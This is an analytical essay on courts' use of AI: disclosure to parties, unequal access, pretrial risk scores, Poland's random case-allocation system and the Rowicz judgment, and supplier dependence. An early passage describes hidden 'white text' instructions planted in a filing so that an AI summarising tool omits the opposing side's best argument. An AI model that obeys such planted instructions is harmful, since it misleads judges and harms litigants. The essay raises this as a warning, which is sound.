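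Courts have dealt with forgery for centuries, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales reminds judges in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). But almost anyone can now produce a convincing fake cheaply, while the other side may need an expert to expose it. If a landlord submits a faked recording of his tenant threatening him, the tenant may not be able to afford an expert. CEPEJ wants courts to train judges to detect deepfakes (guidelines, para. 48), but this training will quickly become outdated, and a judge who overestimates her ability to spot fakes may do more harm than one who asks for the original file.

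The English guidance also warns of "white text", instructions hidden in a document, for instance in white letters on a white background, so that an AI tool can read them but a judge cannot see them. A party could hide an instruction to leave out the other side's best argument, and a judge who relied on the tool's summary might never notice. Satterthwaite similarly warns that sophisticated litigants could manipulate the AI systems that courts use to sort cases (para. 42).

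### Telling the parties when a judge uses AI

Parties may not know that the judge has used AI either. CEPEJ's non-binding guidelines give them a right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI helped produce, and call on courts to document its use in any aspect of judicial decision-making (guidelines, para. 61).

England and Wales take nearly the opposite approach. Under the 2025 guidance, judges generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. They must always read the underlying documents, which should protect parties from misleading summaries. But a party who does not know the judge used a summary has no reason to ask whether she also read the documents.

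In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which complements rather than replaces the guidance. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use, and may use only approved tools. AI may not determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). The statement promises "transparency" in general terms, but neither account mentions a duty to tell the parties about AI use, so the 2025 position appears to stand.

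Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule than judges. Later in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). One argument for treating them differently is that a witness statement is evidence and ought to be the witness's own account, whereas a judge gives reasons that the parties can read and appeal. But those reasons do not show which evidence an AI summary left out, and the only clue the parties in *FJL v TGO* had was false citations.

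Satterthwaite recommends making key information about judicial AI systems public, so that people can challenge them and civil society can oversee them (para. 71(c)). A litigant could then learn that her court has a summarising tool, but not whether the judge used it in her case. CEPEJ's rule is better on this point, though requiring judges to report every spelling correction would make the important disclosures harder to notice. Judges could disclose only the use of AI to summarise evidence, suggest an outcome or draft reasons. If they also shared the summary, both sides could correct it before judgment.

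### Unequal access to legal AI

Equality of arms concerns procedural rights and doesn't entitle both sides to equally good lawyers, but AI can still widen the gap between rich and poor litigants. Satterthwaite writes that large firms can afford specialist research tools, while poorer lawyers and their clients depend on free or cheap ones that may be less accurate (para. 42). She relies on a 2022 law journal article, which predates most of today's tools. Since then, cheap chatbots have given some help to people who previously had none. The English guidance says that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have, but that these litigants can rarely check what it tells them.

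The state may have the advantage in criminal cases. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) examines the use of AI to help with claims of racial bias in California sentencing. It contrasts pretrial risk tools such as COMPAS with the scarcity of tools for people challenging a conviction or sentence.

Some companies sell predictions of how individual judges will rule, which litigants with a choice of courts can use to find a sympathetic judge. Satterthwaite says this arguably lets some litigants "rig the system" (para. 42). Her source on what these products can do is a company's press release, which is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate. Experienced local lawyers have always known which judges are strict, and this knowledge is less useful when cases are assigned at random.

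Satterthwaite reports that in 2019 France became the first country to ban the use of analytics to predict individual judges' behaviour. A ban denies rich litigants this advantage, but it could also make unfair judges harder to expose. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum cases, even though courts had assigned the cases at random. An asylum seeker's lawyer has good reason to want that kind of analysis. Publishing it for everyone would reduce the inequality between litigants without hiding the differences between judges.

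The Paris Bar offers free or cheaper legal AI tools to lawyers who work alone or in firms of two. Satterthwaite recommends that bar associations, states and technology companies consider similar help for small firms and public interest lawyers (para. 70(b)). Her source is the Paris Bar's own submission, and she reports no results from the scheme. Subsidising lawyers' tools doesn't help people who have no lawyer. It also doesn't give lawyers the private data that Satterthwaite says gives an advantage to businesses that often go to court (para. 42). For example, an insurer that has settled 10,000 injury claims can train a model on what claimants accept, while an injured cyclist's lawyer may have the same software but lack the settlement data.

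### The recommendations for criminal justice

Satterthwaite wants courts to hold AI evidence to the same standard as traditional forensic methods, with no exemption for privately owned tools (para. 68(d)). Judges and prosecutors should allow only reliable AI-generated evidence (para. 68(c)). Prosecutors should not base a case on AI evidence unless they are confident that it is rigorously tested and not discriminatory, and that the defence can challenge it after mandatory disclosure (para. 68(a)).

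These rules are sensible and would stop courts from admitting ShotSpotter evidence without a hearing. But a prosecutor may know no more about a company's secret method than the defence does, so her confidence in it is a poor safeguard without independent tests. The rules also deal with AI evidence that prosecutors present in court, and none explicitly requires police to disclose a facial recognition search that only produced a lead. A duty to disclose every AI tool that helped to identify the defendant would close this gap.

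Satterthwaite's most sweeping recommendation is that predictive analytics "should never be used as a basis for prosecution or detention" (para. 68(b)). The EU has banned some crime prediction systems since 2025, but has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, which may include court tools, until December 2027, according to the Council of Europe. Satterthwaite is clearly right about prosecution, because courts convict people for what they have done, and a forecast is not evidence of that.

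Detention before trial is a harder case, because judges often have to predict whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. Banning risk scores leaves them to guess, and they guess badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared bail decisions with the predictions of a machine learning model. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities.

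That is the strongest case for regulated risk scores, because it suggests that courts could jail fewer people without making the public less safe. But "crime" in the study mostly meant failing to appear in court, and the gains depend on judges following the model, which they often do not. Results from real courts are much weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of 22 observational studies that linked risk tools to small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

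The case is weakest for violent crime. In most US jurisdictions, police arrest only 2% to 5% of defendants for a violent felony while they await trial, according to Pollanen. At a rate of 3%, that would be 30 of every 1,000 defendants. A tool at the top of the range Pollanen gives for current instruments is six times as likely to flag one of these 30 as one of the others. If it flags 18 of the 30, it also flags 97 of the other 970. A court that detained everyone it flagged would jail 115 people to prevent 18 violent arrests. For half of its flags to be correct, the tool would have to be about 32 times as likely to flag one of the 30 as one of the others.

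The same arithmetic applies to a judge's predictions, so it is an argument against detaining people for predicted violence, whether software or a human makes the prediction. The problem is much smaller when the outcome is common. If a quarter of defendants will be arrested again for any offense, a flag from an equally good tool would be right about two-thirds of the time.

A narrower rule would therefore be better than a complete ban. A court could use a score as a reason to release someone, but never as a reason to detain them, provided that the formula and its error rates are public and the defence can contest them. Virginia has used a risk tool for a similar purpose since 2003, to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a tentative simulation in which always following the tool's advice would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased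 reoffending. This release-only rule would be hard to enforce, because judges who come to expect a low score may hold its absence against a defendant.

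## Government and company control over court technology

An AI tool controlled by someone outside the court can threaten judicial independence even if it is accurate and open to challenge. A government with that control can influence rulings without telling judges how to rule, by choosing which judge hears a case, measuring judges against the software's output, or punishing those who depart from it. Satterthwaite raises all of these dangers, but her evidence for them varies widely.

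Satterthwaite warns that an algorithm that assigns cases could favour the government or businesses by sending the cases against them to sympathetic judges (para. 39), but she names no system that has done so. She also cites research on China, where courts already use AI to evaluate judges' decisions (para. 58). She repeats the Secretary-General's warning that judges may face reprisals for departing from a tool's recommendation (para. 12), but gives no example.

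Software would make reprisals against judges easier. Without it, a ministry looking for lenient judges would have to read their judgments. If a tool stores its recommendation beside each decision, the ministry can rank judges by how often they disagreed with it. States therefore have good reason to forbid such reprisals before anyone documents a case.

### Poland's random draw

Satterthwaite's example of case allocation is SLPS, which assigns cases to Polish judges by lot. The justice ministry built it, and the minister sets its rules by regulation. According to IRCAI's *Random Allocation of Judges System (System Losowego Przydziału Sędziów / SLPS)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI projects, the system removes "any possibility of human interference".

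The Polish Ministry of Justice describes the procedure in its *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025). SLPS sorts waiting cases into lists by court department and type of case. It generates a random number, divides it by the number of cases on the list, and uses the remainder to pick one. With 40 cases waiting and a random number of 1,234, the remainder is 34, so the system takes the 35th case. It then checks which judges are available, leaving out anyone on long leave or excluded from the case, and draws the reporting judge, who takes charge of the case.

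People still control much of what happens before the random draw. In a November letter to parliament, the deputy justice minister Dariusz Mazur (2025) wrote that full automation is impossible and that court staff will still have to set some of the system's parameters. If someone wrongly records a judge as excluded, the draw will leave her out even if the random selection itself works correctly.

In one draw, Poland's case-assignment system, SLPS, gave 56 cases to a single judge and few or none to others (para. 39). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If ten judges had equal chances at 100 cases, for example, it would be practically impossible for one to receive 56. But SLPS also adjusts for workload, so a judge with a light caseload might receive many cases at once. Satterthwaite doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the imbalance came from that rule, a fault or manipulation.

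Mazur acknowledged that errors in the system's first year were serious and significantly affected allocation, though he called none of those found since December 2023 critical. In October 2025 his minister, Waldemar Żurek, citing IT specialists, alleged that one person in the ministry could determine who got which case, according to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025). He was criticising a system he had inherited from political opponents, and he gave no example of a rigged draw. The ministry commissioned a security audit that covered the source code and was due to end in January 2026. Such an audit can establish whether one person had this power, but may not reveal whether anyone used it.

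Outsiders can already check some of the system's work. In an earlier letter, from March, Mazur (2025) pointed out that the description of the algorithm is public, anyone can look up the report of a draw by case number, and the ministry has released bulk reports since October 2024. In February 2025, the Warsaw court used a draw report to rebut a rumour that only one judge had taken part in the draw for a case about the Justice Fund. It denied the rumour and published the report within three days. The rumour had probably started because SLPS produced a second report, on the draw for lay judges.

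With enough bulk data, researchers could test whether judges close to a government receive more of its cases than they would by chance. This would directly check for the danger Satterthwaite describes without requiring the source code. They could not detect a single rigged draw in an important case this way. To prevent one, a court could finalize the list of eligible judges, then take its random number from a public source such as a national lottery, so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

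### The Rowicz judgment

The Warsaw Regional Court referred its doubts about SLPS to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2025, in Case C-159/25, *Rowicz*. The dispute began with two appeals about late payments, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*. The regional court's college, an administrative body, released the judge assigned to them, and SLPS drew a replacement.

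In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), the Warsaw court asked whether a bench formed in this way is an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It objected that the college had released the first judge without the grounds that Polish law requires, and that a member of the government had developed the system and written its rules. It also objected that nobody could inspect the source code or find out how vulnerable it was to errors and manipulation, that uneven workloads delayed some parties' cases, and that judges could not challenge the allocation in court.

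Advocate General Spielmann, whose opinions advise the Court without binding it, proposed an answer on 19 March 2026. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, he accepted random allocation without human intervention if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. He objected to laws that let a court body take cases away from a judge without stated criteria or reasons, even if the judge agrees. He saw no need for judges to have their own remedy, as long as the parties, or the court on its own initiative, can have the allocation reviewed within the case.

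Spielmann was right to look at what happened before the draw. According to EU Law Radar, a random draw after an irregular removal "launders the irregularity". A court president who wants a strict judge off a fraud case may not care who replaces her, and the replacement will look like the result of chance.

On 15 October 2026, the Court ruled that a bench drawn at random after the original judge asked to be released counts as an independent and impartial tribunal, even if that judge cannot challenge the reallocation, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). The Court added that SLPS should run on transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and interference by unauthorised people.

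This partly answers Satterthwaite's concern. The Court seems to have been more lenient than Spielmann about judges who give up cases voluntarily, but a government trying to influence a case would be more likely to remove a judge who wants to keep it. "Transparent rules" could also mean either a published description of the draw, which Poland has, or code that outsiders can inspect. With only a description, the parties know how the system ought to work but still have to trust that the ministry's software follows it.

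SLPS is also a doubtful example of AI. EU Law Radar notes that a random number generator "is not obviously an AI system", and the steps above, as the ministry describes them, involve no learning from data. CADE nevertheless describes SLPS as powered by AI. Satterthwaite defines AI as technologies that let computers complement or replace human tasks (para. 2), which is broad enough to include SLPS and much ordinary software.

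The Polish case therefore supports her warning about government control much better than her claim that AI makes allocation especially hard to scrutinise, because anyone can understand a lottery and outsiders know what a fair pattern of random draws looks like. An AI system that matched cases to judges by expertise or expected speed would be a bigger problem, because a run of government cases going to one judge might have an innocent explanation that nobody could test.

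Satterthwaite calls Brazil's VICTOR, which screens appeals, one of the most prominent models for speeding up courts (para. 34). If someone altered it to classify a certain type of tax appeal as inadmissible, and staff didn't check, judges might never consider the merits of those appeals. Regular human review of a random sample of rejected appeals would help to catch this. Nobody could use VICTOR to steer a case to a friendly judge, because it only screens appeals.

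### Measuring judges in China

Satterthwaite's account of China relies on *Automating Fairness?*, a 2021 article by Rachel Stern and colleagues. Chinese courts use AI in their work with the stated aim of standardizing decisions. The tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to conform to the model's output. Satterthwaite concludes that such systems may increase political oversight and reduce judges' autonomy (para. 58).

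The monitoring is documented, but Satterthwaite doesn't report how often it led judges to change a decision, or whether anyone lost a promotion for disagreeing with the software. The article she cites appeared before ChatGPT, so it can't show what happens when a court's AI drafts judgments as well as checking them, and she cites no later research on China.

The stated aim of consistent sentencing has merit, since two people who commit the same offence should not receive very different sentences because they came before different judges. Software that shows a judge she has given a shoplifter twice the usual sentence may help her notice a mistake or a prejudice. Satterthwaite also accepts audits of sentencing, provided that the judiciary governs them (para. 51).

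However, a tool can only compare the features it records. If it compares thefts by the value of the goods and the defendant's criminal record, a judge who is lenient with a woman who stole food for her children will look inconsistent, even though the judge had a good reason. The judge can reconsider or explain herself if only she sees the comparison, but if it also goes to the person who decides on her promotion, she has a reason to impose the usual sentence even when she believes it is wrong. Appeal courts also make judges more consistent, but they do so in public, with reasons, and after hearing the parties.

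Keeping all such comparisons secret would protect unfair judges too. A better rule would let researchers publish them but bar ministries and court presidents from using a judge's disagreement with a tool to decide discipline, pay or promotion.

### Dependence on suppliers

A company that supplies a court's technology can gain power over the court even if it has no interest in how cases are decided. Satterthwaite warns that, because few companies sell these tools, courts risk vendor lock-in, where they depend on one supplier and switching is costly or impractical (para. 59). A state might have to keep paying a licence fee or lose access to its own data and custom-built systems, and the company might make money from data it extracts from the courts (para. 45). Trade secrets can also prevent judges from finding out how a company trained a tool, which makes them unable to assess its errors and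 bias.

All of this is plausible, but Satterthwaite does not name any court where it has happened. Her sources for lock-in and the misuse of data are other UN reports.

Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości's procurement notice *Usługi wsparcia i modyfikacji Systemu Losowego Przydziału Spraw (SLPS)* names the ministry as the buyer of support and changes to SLPS, so the courts that use the system are not the contractor's customer. In November 2025 Mazur listed nine faults found since December 2023, and the ministry had filed a request with the contractor for eight of them. One fault appeared after an update, when SLPS wrongly left out absent judges as it divided up a colleague's caseload. The ministry promptly warned all courts, but SLPS did not work correctly again until 29 July 2025, about a month after the fault was found.

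Polish courts thus depend on both the ministry and its contractor. This dependence does not establish lock-in, which would require evidence that another firm could not take over the work at a reasonable price. The case also suggests that trade secrecy is avoidable. The ministry could commission an audit of the source code, so a supplier's refusal probably did not keep the code from judges. A buyer who insists on access before signing can get it. The contract should also say that the court owns its data and can export it in a format that other suppliers can use.

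Building a tool without a big supplier is expensive. Five people spent 13 months gathering and digitising the legal material for a virtual assistant that covers only housing repairs in New York City (para. 27). Many developers of legal help tools rely on grants or investment and have no lasting source of funding (para. 29), so a court that avoids large companies may lose its supplier. A custom-built tool also does not guarantee independence. Only 32 countries host the data centres used to develop complex AI (para. 44), and JudgeGPT was designed for Pakistani judges but runs on an American company's models.

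### Preferences built into the tools

Satterthwaite warns of "epistemic capture" (para. 57), the risk that AI tools could replace the judiciary's own way of producing knowledge with the assumptions of their designers. She argues that a legal system's aims, such as punishment, rehabilitation or redistribution, should not change "through stealth or accident". The threat could come from a government that wants obedient judges or from a company whose product favours the most common way of solving a problem.

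If designers train a sentencing tool to minimise reoffending, for example, it will rank sentences by that result alone, without accounting for whether a long sentence is deserved or what the victim is owed. A judge who uses it every day may come to treat sentencing as predicting reoffending, although no parliament has voted for that change. The civil law judges who worried about precedents also feared foreign ones, which is reasonable where a model's training data includes little local law.

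Satterthwaite supports this argument with theory and judges' concerns, not measurements. Experiments by Suttle and Lillis make it more credible, since they found that the choice of model could change which side won. Researchers could test the argument by checking whether the reasons in judgments grew more alike among courts that adopted the same tool than among courts that didn't.

### Whether judges should choose the tools

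Satterthwaite's main remedy is to let judges decide whether to use AI and which tools to adopt (paras. 65(a) and 71(a)). If this rule had applied in Poland, the justice minister could not have imposed his own allocation system on the courts.

Judges would need expertise and money to use this power. Satterthwaite wants them to be able to consult technologists, lawyers and the public (para. 62), but many start with very little expertise, as Jaitley and colleagues' survey of US federal judges showed. The state funding she recommends is for guidelines (para. 65(c)), which cost far less than buying and testing software. A ministry that keeps the technology budget can pay for the tool it prefers and refuse to fund the others.

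The remedy also does little for a judge whose own superiors pressure her. In *Rowicz*, the disputed decision to release a judge came from a body of the court itself. In China, by Satterthwaite's account, the courts themselves built AI into their work. She mentions both "individual and judiciary-wide independence" (para. 71(a)), but a rule that puts "judges" in charge may in practice put court presidents in charge of everyone else.

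Żurek's reform of SLPS has a similar weakness. The system used to draw all three members of a panel, which he said left some judges running between hearings and slowed cases down. New rules took effect on 1 November 2025, according to a ministry reply published by the Sejm, Poland's lower house of parliament. The system now draws only the reporting judge. The head of the court department picks the other two, following a procedure that the court president sets and the college reviews, according to 300Polityka. This may well save time, but the two judges picked by the department head can outvote the one chosen by lot.

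Satterthwaite also recommends pilots, consultation and transparency about a tool's assumptions and training data (para. 71(b)). A pilot in a few courts might have caught the serious errors in SLPS's first year, but it could not have caught the fault that appeared after a later update, so courts need to repeat their tests whenever a supplier changes the software. Consultation lets lawyers and the public raise objections, but a court president can ignore them. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025), which she recommends as a reference (para. 65(c)), can help a judiciary write its own rules but cannot force a ministry or a court president to obey them.

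Publishing key information about court AI (para. 71(c)) would do more, because people outside the hierarchy could act on it. For case allocation, that information should include the list of eligible judges and the reasons for each exclusion and any later change of judge. A party could then ask a court to review the allocation, as Spielmann proposed, even if the excluded or replaced judge was afraid to complain.
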